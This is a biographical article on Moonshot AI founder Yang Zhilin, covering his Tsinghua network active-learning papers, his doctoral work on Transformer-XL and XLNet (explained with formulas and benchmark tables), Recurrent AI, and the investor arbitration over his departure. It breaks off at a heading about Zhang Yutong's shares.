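# Yang Zhilin's career from Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon to Moonshot AI

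## Who Yang Zhilin is and what he studied at Tsinghua

Yang Zhilin (杨植麟), who publishes as Zhilin Yang, is a Chinese machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, born in November 1992 in Shantou, Guangdong. He is co-founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi language models. Earlier, he co-founded Recurrent AI, a sales software company, and as a doctoral student he co-wrote Transformer-XL and XLNet, two well-known 2019 papers on language models.

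He became widely known in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a very large model that anyone may download and run. *Who is Zhilin Yang?* (Combs, 2026) reported on 17 July that US shares fell on the model's debut, and ChinaTechNews.com's *Yang Zhilin* (2026) put the loss at hundreds of billions of dollars across AI and chip companies. Sources differ on the release date. Sina's *月之暗面杨植麟* (2026), a repost of a profile by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, gives 26 July. The original, Caixin's *【商圈】月之暗面杨植麟* (2026), appears beside Caixin headlines that report the launch on 17 July and the formal open release on 28 July, so the profile's date probably refers to the open release.

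The main dates of his career follow. Those after 2019 come largely from Caixin Global, whose English summary of the same profile is machine-generated.

- 2011: enters Tsinghua University in Beijing to study thermal engineering, then changes to computer science.
- 2015: graduates and starts a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.
- 2016: co-founds Recurrent AI while still a doctoral student.
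- 2019: publishes Transformer-XL and XLNet, finishes the doctorate and returns to China.
- 2021: takes part in two early Chinese language-model projects, Huawei Cloud's Pangu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Wu Dao.
- 2023: leaves Recurrent AI and founds Moonshot AI, which launches its Kimi chatbot in October.
- July 2025: Moonshot releases Kimi K2.
- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3.

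### Some basic notions

A language model is a program trained to predict text. Given the start of a sentence, it computes a probability for each possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. It picks one, adds it to the text and predicts again. By repeating this, it can write, answer questions and carry out tasks.

The model's parameters are adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Training changes them little by little so that the text that actually came next gets a higher probability. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

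Pre-training is the first and largest stage of this process, in which a model learns from a large amount of unlabelled text, meaning text in which nobody has marked the right answers. No marking is needed because the next token in the text is the right answer. Before pre-training became standard, a shortage of hand-marked examples often limited machine-learning projects, and Yang spent his undergraduate years working on that problem.

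Most language models use the Transformer, a neural-network design introduced in 2017. The recurrent networks that were common before it processed text in order and carried a running summary from token to token, so details from far back tended to fade. In a Transformer, each token can draw directly on other tokens, and the model computes how much weight to give each one. The drawback is that the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs and a text of 200,000 tokens has 40 billion.

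That is one reason a model has a limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Yang worked on this limit as a researcher and later made a large context window a selling point of the first Kimi chatbot, which could take in 200,000 Chinese characters, according to Caixin Global.

### From thermal engineering to computer science

Yang came to programming relatively late. He had nearly chosen the humanities when his high school selected him for its informatics-olympiad programme, which trains pupils for competitions in programming and algorithms. NDTV's *Who Is Yang Zhilin?*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says he started intensive training at 17 and went on to compete in China's National Olympiad in Informatics.

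The competition won him a place at Tsinghua, but accounts differ on how high he finished. InternetUA's *Китайський ШІ-тигр. Хто такий Ян Чжилінь* (2026), a Ukrainian profile, says he won a first prize in the national olympiad and was admitted directly because of it. Other accounts place the first prize at the provincial level, in Guangdong. Caixin's summary, the better source, says only that the programme led to Tsinghua.

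Yang entered Tsinghua in 2011 to study thermal engineering. (The English summary has "thermodynamics", but the Chinese text names the engineering course, 热能工程.) In his second year he decided that computers interested him more, and he changed subjects. He later told Tsinghua's computer-science alumni association, in an interview quoted by Sina, that a Haruki Murakami novel had played a part. He said he had forgotten everything in it except a brilliant programmer, who made him long to write code late at night. He ranked first in his class and got full marks in every programming course, according to Caixin Global, and InternetUA also reports that he graduated first in his group in 2015.

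### Tang Jie and his group

Also in his second year, Yang joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, who publishes as Jie Tang. Tang is a professor in Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group. He lists data mining, social networks, machine learning and knowledge graphs (databases of facts stored as links between things) among his interests, along with artificial general intelligence, a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. When Yang arrived, the group mainly studied networks. It ran ArnetMiner, a search site for academic papers and their authors, which gave students a large real network to experiment on.

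Tang has said that Yang joined in the first half of his second year and became the core of the team within weeks. In 2014, recommending him for Tsinghua's highest scholarship, Tang called him the most outstanding and most gifted student he had met in recent years. Sina reports the remark and InternetUA reports a version from CNN, so there is little doubt that Tang made it, though a teacher's recommendation for a prize is not a neutral assessment. The publication record does support the early start. The bibliography *Zhilin Yang*, on the site csauthors.net, begins in 2013 with a paper on a "social analytic engine" for large networks.

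Tang now competes with his former student. He later co-founded Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, which develops its own language models, and is its chief scientist. According to the Caixin profile, Zhipu's shares fell 28.49% on the day Kimi K3 came out, their largest one-day fall since listing. The profile gives the release date as 26 July 2026, but that was a Sunday, so the shares cannot have fallen that day. The fall most likely followed the launch in mid-July.

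### Choosing what to label

Yang's first two papers as lead author appeared in 2014. Both are about how a program can learn to classify the parts of a network when people have labelled only a few of them. Labelling takes time and money. Active learning reduces the amount needed by having the program select which examples a person should label next, instead of choosing them at random. The program commonly selects the examples whose classification is most uncertain.

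This rule can waste effort on a network by picking an isolated item that is highly uncertain but whose label has no bearing on any other. Linked items tend to have related labels, so one well-placed label may settle many others. In *Active Learning for Networked Data Based on Non-progressive Diffusion Model*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2014) looked for the set of items whose labels would have the widest effect.

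Their starting point was a standard model called a factor graph, which gives every possible assignment of labels *y* a probability:

P(y) = (1/Z) · exp( Σ θᵢ f(yᵢ, xᵢ) + Σ θᵢⱼ g(yᵢ, yⱼ) )

The first sum measures how well each label fits the item's own features *xᵢ*, and the second how well the labels of linked items fit each other. The program learns the parameters θ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Exact calculation is infeasible when the network contains loops. The usual approximation, loopy belief propagation, repeatedly passes messages about each item's likely label to its neighbours.

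What was new in the paper was to treat this message passing as the spread of influence through a crowd. An earlier method had done so too, but on the assumption that an item, once influenced, stays influenced. Yang and his co-authors objected that an uncertain item does not behave like that: its probability may hover around 0.5 and tip one way in one round and the other way in the next. So they used a "non-progressive" model, in which an item is active at each step only if enough of its neighbours were active at the step before. The required number is

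t(v) = min{ ⌈η (μ_max − μ(v)) d(v)⌉, d(v) }

where μ(v) is the item's uncertainty, μ_max the highest uncertainty in the network, d(v) the item's number of links and η a constant. Uncertain items are thus easily swayed, and items with many links need more active neighbours.

The task is then to choose *k* items to label so that as many as possible of the most uncertain items become active and stay active. The authors proved this NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Their algorithm, MaxCo, fixes a target group of uncertain items and looks for a small set of labels that would activate it, discarding candidates greedily. It then adjusts the size of the target, repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes, until the labels needed just fit the limit of *k*. They also proved a limit on how far the greedy step can fall short of the best solution,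 but only when the target is every unlabelled item and the thresholds meet a further condition.

They tested how well the program could infer the type of relationship between two people in four networks. Each run began with 10 random labels and added 10 at a time. The scores below are averages of F1, a measure that falls when the program misses true cases or reports false ones.

| Network | Relationship to infer | Relationships | MaxCo | Best rival | Random choice |
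|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor (from ArnetMiner) | adviser and student | 6,096 | 76.2% | 69.6% | 63.7% |
| Mobile (logs of 107 phones) | friends | 314 | 75.3% | 69.5% | 50.2% |
| Slashdot (technology news site) | friends | 370 | 80.0% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Enron (company emails) | manager and subordinate | 100 | 87.9% | 86.3% | 85.9% |

MaxCo came first on all four, though its lead over the best rival was large on only two. Picking the most uncertain items gave slightly better plain accuracy than MaxCo on Enron, but it did badly on Coauthor and Mobile, where its results got worse as labels were added. Yang and colleagues found that this method selected too many examples of one kind, while MaxCo's choices were more balanced.

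The second paper, *Active Learning for Streaming Networked Data* (Yang, Tang and Zhang, 2014), addresses a harder version of the problem. Items arrive one after another, as posts do on a social network, and the program must decide immediately whether to request a label for each one, without being able to revisit the decision. The data may also change over time so that earlier patterns no longer hold, a problem known as concept drift.

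Their rule is based on a quantity they named structural variability. The model gives each assignment of labels an "energy", which is low when the labels fit the data and each other. Structural variability is the gap in energy between the program's best assignment for the unlabelled items and the worst possible one, so it measures how much the missing labels could still matter. Labelling more items never increases it, and it is zero once every item has a label. The program requests a label when the estimated reduction in structural variability is at least a set amount. In a large star-shaped network, it generally requests a label for the central item. If many new items link to an old cluster but belong to a different class, labelling the best-connected new item also corrects many of the others.

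The method also keeps a fixed number of items in memory. When a new item would exceed the limit, the program drops the one whose loss should matter least, based on its links and age. On a network of 45,275 films, a limit of 2,000 items made the program about six times faster and lowered F1 by less than two points.

The other tests used Weibo posts, Slashdot relationships and academic papers. With unlimited memory, the method's F1 was on average 5 to 10% higher than its rivals', and labelling a tenth of the items worked nearly as well as labelling all of them. The advantage looks smaller in the combined test, with 1,000 items in memory and a tenth of them labelled. When Yang and colleagues kept their memory rule but asked for labels at random, F1 fell by only 1.7 to 2.9 points, so a good part of the result came from choosing which items to keep in memory.

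Yang is the first author of both papers and Tang the second. In computer science, the first author is normally the person who did most of the work. Yang was in his third year when the earlier paper appeared at a conference in New York in February 2014. He is third of five authors, including Zhang and Tang, on *COSNET*, a 2015 paper about recognising the same person's accounts on several social networks.

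*Multi-Modal Bayesian Embeddings for Learning Social Knowledge Graphs*, an August 2015 preprint, is closer to his later field. Its method, GenVector, links members of a social network to concepts in a knowledge base, such as a researcher to a research topic. It represents both words and people as lists of numbers (embeddings) and connects them through a shared set of hidden topics. GenVector beat earlier methods on three datasets and lowered the error rate in a test on a live system. Yang's work now involved language, and he was still concerned with labels. When he was a third-year doctoral student, NVIDIA's fellowship page *Zhilin Yang* described his aim as enabling AI to learn language without "a large, static labeled dataset".

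### Zhang Yutao and Zhou Xinyu

Zhang Yutao, third author of the streaming paper and first author of *COSNET*, later co-founded Recurrent AI with Yang and then became co-founder and chief technology officer of Moonshot. Caixin Global calls him Yang's classmate, but their university addresses on *COSNET* suggest they may have started in different years. Yang's ends in 11, the year he entered Tsinghua, and Zhang's ends in 13. If the numbers mean the same thing for both, Zhang enrolled in his course two years later, perhaps as a graduate student. The papers show that the two worked together in Tang's group by 2014, well before they had a company.

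Yang formed and played drums in a student rock band called Splay, which he named after the splay tree, a data structure. He knew Zhou Xinyu, Moonshot's co-founder for model training, through the band, where Zhou played guitar. Some accounts also list Wu Yuxin, another Moonshot co-founder, as a member, but Caixin's summary names only Zhou.

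## Doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon, Google Brain and Facebook

Yang started his doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon in 2015. His advisers were Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a deep-learning researcher who also led AI research at Apple for part of that time, and William Cohen, who moved to Google while Yang was his student. Yang finished in 2019, according to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026). A copy of his homepage on NetAtlas lists the same year and advisers. Apple tried to hire him, but he returned to China to work on Recurrent AI.

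His thesis was called *Advances in Generative Feature Learning*. A generative model learns by predicting or producing data, and its features are the internal representations it forms, which can then help with other tasks. The subject follows from his undergraduate work, since a model that learns useful features from unlabelled text needs far fewer labelled examples afterwards. According to the Siebel Scholars biography *Zhilin Yang*, he produced 12 papers in two years, nine as first author.

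### Facebook, then Google

During his doctorate, Yang also worked at Facebook AI Research and at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. His biographies give no dates for either, but Facebook most likely came first, in 2017 or early 2018. NVIDIA's page *Zhilin Yang*, from his third year, mentions only Facebook. The Siebel biography, which counts one more paper and so is probably later, adds Google Brain.

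*Mastering the Dungeon* (2017) is the paper most likely to have come from Yang's time at Facebook. It is about teaching a program to follow instructions in a text adventure game, using examples from paid online workers who competed to write the most useful ones. This fits the NVIDIA page, which lists "interacting with humans in an environment" among his methods, but the paper's link to Facebook is an inference.

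In 2018 Yang published two papers, each co-written with a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *GLoMo* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), written with Yann LeCun of Facebook and New York University, trained a network on unlabelled data to find relations between words or pixels, then reused those relations in other tasks. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), written with Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal, presented 113,000 questions that a program can answer only by combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Both papers list Carnegie Mellon as Yang's only affiliation, so *GLoMo* is not evidence that he was at Facebook when he wrote it.

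Yang's time at Google is easier to date. He was there by January 2019, since the version of *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) dated 18 January lists him under Google Brain alone, with a Google email address. The conference version of that July adds Carnegie Mellon. He was probably at Google in 2018 too, because the Siebel biography mentions Google but not Transformer-XL. When he left is less clear. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) lists him under Carnegie Mellon only, which suggests that he did that work after his time at Google or outside it.

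### Zihang Dai and the other co-authors

Yang and Zihang Dai, another doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, were equal lead authors of Yang's two best-known papers. They had already worked together on *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), with Salakhutdinov and Cohen. A softmax is the last step in a language model, which turns scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. The four argued that a single softmax was too restrictive for natural language, so they mixed several together.

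Their model lowered perplexity on Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text, from 58.8 to 55.97. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty, so lower is better. At a perplexity of 50, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

Yang's name came before Dai's on that paper. According to its footnote, Transformer-XL reverses the order, and XLNet reverses it again. The same six people wrote both:

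- **Transformer-XL:** Zihang Dai, Zhilin Yang, Yiming Yang, Jaime Carbonell, Quoc V. Le and Ruslan Salakhutdinov.
- **XLNet:** Zhilin Yang, Zihang Dai, Yiming Yang, Jaime Carbonell, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Quoc V. Le.

Cohen is not an author of Transformer-XL or XLNet, although XLNet's reference list names him as an author of Transformer-XL. The four people who wrote both papers with Yang and Dai made up Dai's thesis committee (Dai 2019, *Improving Deep Generative Modeling with Applications*). The two papers therefore belong to Dai's doctorate as much as to Yang's.

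### Transformer-XL: carrying text over from one segment to the next

An autoregressive model predicts each token from the ones before it. The probability it gives to a whole text is the product of these predictions:

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Ideally, each prediction would draw on all the earlier text, but the number of token pairs grows so quickly with length that this took too much computation for long texts. Researchers therefore cut their training text into segments, typically a few hundred characters long, and trained the model on each one separately.

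This meant that nothing in one segment could inform a prediction in the next, however relevant it was. The cuts also fell at arbitrary points, often in the middle of a sentence, so the model had to predict the first few tokens of every segment with almost no context. Dai and colleagues called this context fragmentation. Testing was also slow, because the usual procedure gave each prediction as much context as possible by moving the segment forward one token at a time and recomputing everything.

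Transformer-XL (for "extra long") keeps the results of earlier computation. A Transformer consists of a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, known as its hidden state, and passes it to the layer above. Transformer-XL stores the hidden states of the previous segment, and each layer then works from a longer sequence:

h̃ = [ SG(h_previous) ∘ h_new ]

Here h_previous is the stored states from the layer below, h_new is the new segment's states from that same layer, and ∘ joins the two end to end. Tokens in the new segment can draw on both parts. SG means "stop gradient", so training treats the stored states as fixed and does not work back through the steps that produced them, which limits the computation required.

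The stored states already contain information from further back, so the model's reach grows with the number of layers. In the paper's diagrams, for example, segments are four tokens long, so token 16 is the last one in the fourth segment.

| Layers | Tokens within reach, separate segments | Tokens within reach, Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13–16 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 13–16 | 5–16 |
| 3 | 13–16 | 1–16 |

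With one layer, the model can use token 16's own segment and the stored one before it when processing that token. With two, it can also use tokens 5 to 8 indirectly, because it had access to them when it computed the first-layer states for tokens 9 to 12. A third layer adds another segment in the same way, so the maximum reach is roughly the number of layers times the segment length. The paper's largest character-level model had 24 layers and stored up to 784 characters in training, so its limit was about 18,800 characters. However, distant text affects the result only through many intermediate steps, and a model may make little use of it.

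### Why stored states need relative positions

Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so the original Transformer adds a code for each token's position to its input. This fails when a model reuses states from an earlier segment. Yang and Le (2019) gave an example in *Transformer-XL*, a post on Google's research blog. If two consecutive segments each have positions 0, 1, 2, 3, the combined sequence has positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, and the model cannot distinguish the positions of tokens that are in the same place in each segment.

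Dai and colleagues replaced absolute positions with distances. A token needs only to have information about how far back another token is, and that distance stays correct across a boundary. In their design, the score that determines how much token *i* draws on an earlier token *j* has four parts:

Aᵢⱼ = EᵢᵀW_qᵀW_E Eⱼ + EᵢᵀW_qᵀW_R Rᵢ₋ⱼ + uᵀW_E Eⱼ + vᵀW_R Rᵢ₋ⱼ

*E* represents a token's content and *Rᵢ₋ⱼ* the distance between the two tokens. The model learns the *W* matrices and the vectors *u* and *v*. The first part measures how well the contents of the two tokens match. The second lets different tokens draw on different distances. The third gives some tokens more weight wherever they occur, and the fourth favours some distances regardless of content.

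Peter Shaw and colleagues had already used relative positions for machine translation in 2018, but with only the first two parts. Dai and colleagues also computed *R* from a fixed formula instead of learning a separate code for each distance, so the model could handle longer distances in testing than in training.

### What Transformer-XL achieved

The model set records on five standard tests. Two of them are scored in bits per character, the average number of bits needed to encode each character using the model's predictions. A lower score is better, as with perplexity.

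| Test | Text | Measure | Previous best | Transformer-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 28,000 full Wikipedia articles | perplexity | 20.5 | 18.3 |
| enwik8 | 100 million bytes of raw Wikipedia text | bits per character | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| text8 | 100 million characters of simplified Wikipedia text | bits per character | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| One Billion Word | sentences in shuffled order | perplexity | 23.7 | 21.8 |
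| Penn Treebank | 1 million training tokens | perplexity | 55.3 | 54.5 |

The Penn Treebank record excludes models with an extra fine-tuning step. With that step, Yang and Dai's 2017 softmax model did slightly better, at 54.44.

The gains did not come from model size, since on enwik8 a 12-layer Transformer-XL with 41 million parameters equalled an ordinary 64-layer Transformer with 235 million. On WikiText-103, a smaller version had a perplexity of 26.8, which rose to 29.0 without the stored states and to 27.9 when Shaw's relative positions replaced its own. Stored states also lowered perplexity from 27.1 to 25.2 on One Billion Word, where sentences are shuffled and earlier ones are irrelevant, so that improvement must have come from fixing context fragmentation.

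Dai and colleagues reported that Transformer-XL used context 80% longer than recurrent networks did and 450% longer than ordinary Transformers did. They measured the longest context that still brought a worthwhile improvement. These headline figures come from different pairs of models (900 words against 500, and 700 against 128) and cover only the hardest tenth of the predictions. Over all predictions, the lengths were 700 words against 300 and 500 against 128, so the advantage over recurrent networks was larger and the advantage over Transformers was smaller.

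They also reported that their model ran more than 1,800 times faster in testing than one that wastefully recomputed everything for each token. That was with an attention length of 3,800 characters. At 800 characters, it was 363 times faster.

### XLNet: predicting words in any order

Transformer-XL predicts text from left to right. This suits writing but is a handicap for understanding a finished text, where the words after a gap are as informative as those before it. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, avoids this limit. Its training hides about 15% of the tokens behind a mask symbol, and the model fills them in from the text on both sides. By 2019, BERT was the leading method for tasks such as answering questions about a passage.

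Yang and Dai's group pointed to two weaknesses in BERT. BERT is trained on text containing a mask symbol that never appears in the text it later processes, and it predicts each hidden token independently of the other hidden tokens. XLNet was their attempt to combine context from both sides with autoregressive prediction, which has neither weakness.

The method is to vary the order of prediction. A text of *T* tokens has T! possible orders (a five-token text has 120), and training draws one at random each time. The objective is

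max_θ E_z [ Σₜ log p_θ( x_zₜ | x_z₁, …, x_zₜ₋₁ ) ]

where *z* is the random order, *zₜ* the position that comes *t*-th in that order, and *E_z* the average over all orders. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make the right tokens as probable as possible. Because a given token sometimes comes early in the order and sometimes late, the model learns to predict it from any combination of the others, on either side. The text itself is never shuffled. Each token keeps its true position, and only the order of prediction changes.

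Yang and colleagues illustrated the difference from BERT with the text "New York is a city". Suppose that both models have to predict "New" and "York" from the rest, and that XLNet's random order is "is, a, city, New, York". Their objectives are then:

- BERT: log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city)
- XLNet: log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | New, is a city)

"York" is much more likely after "New". XLNet's training makes use of that connection, while BERT's treats the two words as unrelated guesses.

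In left-to-right prediction the next position is obvious, but with random orders the model must be given the position of the token it is predicting, but not the token itself. When the same token later helps to predict others, the model needs its content as well. XLNet therefore keeps two representations of each token, one with the content and one with only the position and the preceding context. It needs the second only in pre-training. Because the task was still hard to learn, XLNet predicts only the last tokens in each order, about one in six. It also uses the stored states and relative positions of Transformer-XL, from which it gets its name.

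### BERT, RoBERTa and the effect of more training

Yang and colleagues reported that XLNet beat BERT on 20 tasks, including question answering, judging whether one statement follows from another, sentiment analysis and document ranking. But the full XLNet was trained on about 158 gigabytes of text, compared with 13 for BERT, so the result did not show how much of the improvement came from the new training objective.

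In *RoBERTa* (2019), Yinhan Liu and colleagues argued that Google had seriously undertrained BERT. They kept BERT's basic method of filling in masked words but trained the model longer on much more text, and they matched or exceeded the published results of later models, including XLNet.

The final XLNet paper compares XLNet with BERT using the same text and nearly the same training settings. XLNet beat the best of three BERT variants on all 11 datasets, mostly by modest margins. On MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, XLNet scored 88.4% against BERT's 87.3%. The largest gap was on RTE, a small test of the same kind, where XLNet scored 81.2% against BERT's 74.0%.

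The authors also trained XLNet on all their data with RoBERTa's settings. It beat RoBERTa on six of eight language-understanding tests, some by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, and narrowly lost the other two. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams, the two comparisons together give a fairly clear picture:

| Training text | Filling in masked words | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| 13 GB | 75.1% (BERT) | 77.4% |
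| About 160 GB | 83.2% (RoBERTa) | 85.4% |

XLNet's design added about two points at either scale, and the heavier training added about eight with either design. These figures are rough because the scores come from separate experiments and the two larger collections of text were not identical. Still, they support Liu and colleagues' main point and suggest that XLNet brought a real but smaller improvement.

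Part of that improvement came from Transformer-XL rather than the new objective. In a test with smaller models on SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, BERT scored 76.3. Training a Transformer-XL to fill in masked words raised the score to 79.6, and using the permutation objective instead raised it to about 81.

### After left-to-right models prevailed

Neither design became the basis of today's large language models. After GPT-3 (2020), most developers trained their models to predict the next token from left to right, and improved them by adding parameters, data and computing power. Yang and Dai had been right to favour autoregressive prediction over masking, but predicting tokens in random order fell out of general use. One likely reason is that a model generating text can see only the earlier words, so it gains little from training with later ones. Left-to-right training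 is also simpler, and the model learns from predicting every token instead of one in six.

Transformer-XL's stored states remained in use for longer. *Efficient Transformers* (2020), a survey of ways to reduce the computation attention requires, treated them as a separate approach that links neighbouring blocks of text rather than thinning out the attention calculation. *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models* (2021) used Transformer-XL as the short-term memory of a larger system, but noted that the extra context is still "local", meaning that it covers only the text just before the current passage.

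Developers later found more efficient ways to compute attention over long texts. Most large models, including Moonshot's Kimi, now rely on a long context window instead of passing states from one segment to the next. They still store intermediate results for earlier tokens while generating text, which avoids recomputation much as Transformer-XL did. Relative positions have also become common, usually through rotary embeddings, a 2021 method that encodes distance by rotating the numbers that represent each token.

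## Recurrent AI and the dispute over his departure

Yang co-founded Recurrent AI (循环智能) with Zhang Yutao and Chen Qicong in 2016, before he wrote Transformer-XL and XLNet. He was 23 and near the start of his doctorate. Pandaily reported in *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration* (November 2024) that all three founders came from Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering laboratory, where Tang Jie taught. Caixin Global calls Chen a Carnegie Mellon alumnus, and both may be right.

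### What Recurrent AI sold

Recurrent sells software to companies' marketing and customer-service departments. The newsletter asiabits describes the business simply as analysing sales calls. Such programs transcribe recorded conversations and classify what was said, for example to find buyers who seem ready to purchase or to show managers where salespeople lose customers. At a large company, nobody could listen to every call. The software has to process language, so the business was close to Yang's research.

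Recurrent AI raised nearly $100 million from investors including HSG (formerly Sequoia China), ZhenFund, GSR Ventures and Boyu Capital, according to Caixin Global. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI 3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024), Zhang Yutong, a Tsinghua graduate who worked at GSR, invested in Recurrent in 2016. She is now president of Moonshot, whose chief technology officer has a similar name, Zhang Yutao.

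Chen was Recurrent's chief executive. Yang's duties are less clear. He was a doctoral student in Pittsburgh for the company's first three years, so he could hardly have managed it day to day, but he had a founder's share. Company-register data in DoNews' *估值升至500亿美元，月之暗面为赴港上市“排雷”？*, from October 2026, show that Yang, Chen and Zhang Yutao each own 27.19% of a Beijing affiliate. Chen controls the affiliate, and Yang is a director and its manager. Outside investors in Chinese start-ups often hold their shares in a parent company abroad, so these percentages may not match the founders' stakes in the whole business.

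### Why he went back to China

When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, some commentators asked why Yang had not built his company in the United States, and others blamed US immigration policy. Combs, in *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says*, quoted a reply on X in which Salakhutdinov, Yang's doctoral adviser, complained of "a lot of confusion and misinformation" about Yang's visa and the lottery for H-1B work permits. Salakhutdinov said Yang had several opportunities at US technology companies, including Apple, but was determined to go back and build a start-up. Yang had told him he would regret it for the rest of his life if he did not at least try to start his own company. Since Yang had co-founded Recurrent three years earlier, he presumably meant committing himself to a company full time.

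Salakhutdinov had advised against the move. "That's not what I would have done in his shoes," he told the Wall Street Journal, NDTV reported. A fellow doctoral student told the newspaper that Yang was confident he could build models to rival OpenAI's and Google's if he had enough money and computing power. Yang also thought large technology companies were too slow at turning AI research into products, according to Caixin Global.

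It is not certain that Apple made a formal offer. The headline of Combs's article refers to one, but the post itself mentions only opportunities. Caixin Global reports that Apple also tried to recruit Yang for a position in its China operation. This counts against the visa explanation, because he turned that job down too, and it would not have required permission to work in the United States. Salakhutdinov, who had worked at Apple, was well placed to know about its interest in Yang.

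He called the US immigration process "quite intimidating and uncertain" even for the best graduates, though he noted that many of his foreign students do stay. But the available evidence suggests that Yang would probably have left anyway.

### Pangu, Wu Dao and a possible Tsinghua post

Back in China, Yang took part in two early attempts to build very large Chinese language models. In one, Recurrent worked with Huawei Cloud on Pangu, which Huawei released in 2021 and presented as the industry's first Chinese-language model with 100 billion parameters. Some profiles give 2020 for this work, which may be when development began.

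Sun (2024), writing for the business site TMTPost, credits Yang with a critical role in Pangu's core technologies but does not say which parts he worked on. Recurrent's role as a partner is therefore better established than Yang's personal contribution.

Accounts also differ on Yang's role in Wu Dao, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's 2021 project. Some profiles say that he led a team on it, while Caixin Global says only that he participated. Tang Jie led the project as a whole. Yang may have been in charge of one part, but it is safer to say only that he took part.

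*China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) calls Yang "a former Tsinghua University professor". Caixin's much fuller account of his career includes no such post, so the claim needs confirmation from the university. It could be true, since researchers often hold a university post while working at a company. If Yang did hold one, it was probably between his return in 2019 and the founding of Moonshot in 2023.

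### The split from Recurrent

Yang decided to start Moonshot at the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two years later, he explained the separation in a statement quoted by Beijing Business Today. He said that he and Chen had agreed in February 2023 that Moonshot would be a separate company and that Recurrent would receive some of its shares for free. There were written records of their discussions. Recurrent's stake came to 9.5% of Moonshot's original stock.

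Yang also said that he gave up half his stake in Recurrent without payment and helped the company sell some of its Moonshot shares. According to DoNews' *IPO前夜，月之暗面还埋着一颗7亿美元的雷* (2026), the sale was meant to ease a cash shortage that followed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a US bank that many start-ups used.

Some of Recurrent's investors also backed the new company, but others, including GSR, did not. In November 2024, five of Recurrent's seven investors filed a case at the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre, TechNode reported. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which a tribunal makes a binding decision.

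The five were GSR Ventures, Eminence Ventures, Boyu Capital, WestSummit Capital and Zoo Capital. Pandaily also counts Recurrent itself as a claimant. Sun's article names Sequoia China and Caixin Global's summary names 5Y Capital, but neither firm appears in the other lists. Sequoia China was also an early investor in Moonshot, which makes it an unlikely claimant.

### The accusations against Yang and Zhang Yutao

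In their original complaint, the five investors allege that Yang and Zhang Yutao began raising money and set up Moonshot before they had the necessary waivers. Founders who take outside money commonly promise to work for their company full time, and to leave for a new one they need a waiver, in which the investors agree in writing not to enforce that promise.

Recurrent's lawyers made wider claims in a letter to Moonshot's investors dated 11 March 2026. Reuters saw the letter and described it in a report that appeared as AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026). The lawyers alleged that:

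- Yang and Zhang Yutao set up Moonshot without authority from Recurrent's board;
- the two men made false statements to Recurrent's investors and enriched themselves at its expense;
- servers holding vital language-model data went from Recurrent to a Moonshot subsidiary in April 2023 without authorisation;
- someone deleted other important data in September 2024 on Zhang Yutao's instructions;
- Zhang Yutong received a large personal shareholding in Moonshot and deliberately hid it from Recurrent's shareholders.

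Reuters could not determine whether these allegations were accurate, and the lawyers gave no evidence for the claims about data. If a tribunal upheld the data claims, they could cause Moonshot more trouble than the argument over waivers, because they concern who owned the material the company started with. Yang and Zhang Yutao are still directors of Recurrent's holding company, although Recurrent's lawyers accuse them of wrongdoing.

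### Yang's defence

Yang denies wrongdoing. In his 2024 statement he said every Recurrent director, including those appointed by outside investors, signed a resolution approving the new company. Recurrent and Moonshot then signed an agreement that settled Recurrent's shareholding, released him and Zhang Yutao from their full-time duties and set terms for cooperation. He said he had completed every step his contracts required before he left.

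David Morrison of the law firm MinterEllison, who represents both men and Moonshot, said in November 2024 that the case had no basis in law or fact. TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Faces Arbitration by Former Investors, Defense Lawyer to File Counterclaim* (2024) reports that Morrison promised a counterclaim, but in Reuters and the Chinese reports he promised a defence, so "counterclaim" is probably a mistranslation.

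Both denials came more than a year before the lawyers' letter, so they are not a reply to its claims about data. Yang and Zhang Yutao did not respond when Reuters asked for comment, and Moonshot declined to comment.

The two sides may disagree mainly about when the board gave its approval. Allen Zhu, GSR's managing partner, says the directors signed the resolution only in January 2024, about ten months after Moonshot's founding and a month before it closed a $1 billion investment led by Alibaba. In that case, every director could have signed, as Yang says, even if he lacked authority when he began, as the investors say. Much would depend on whether later approval was enough and whether Chen could commit Recurrent by himself in February 2023.

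### Zhang Yutong's shares

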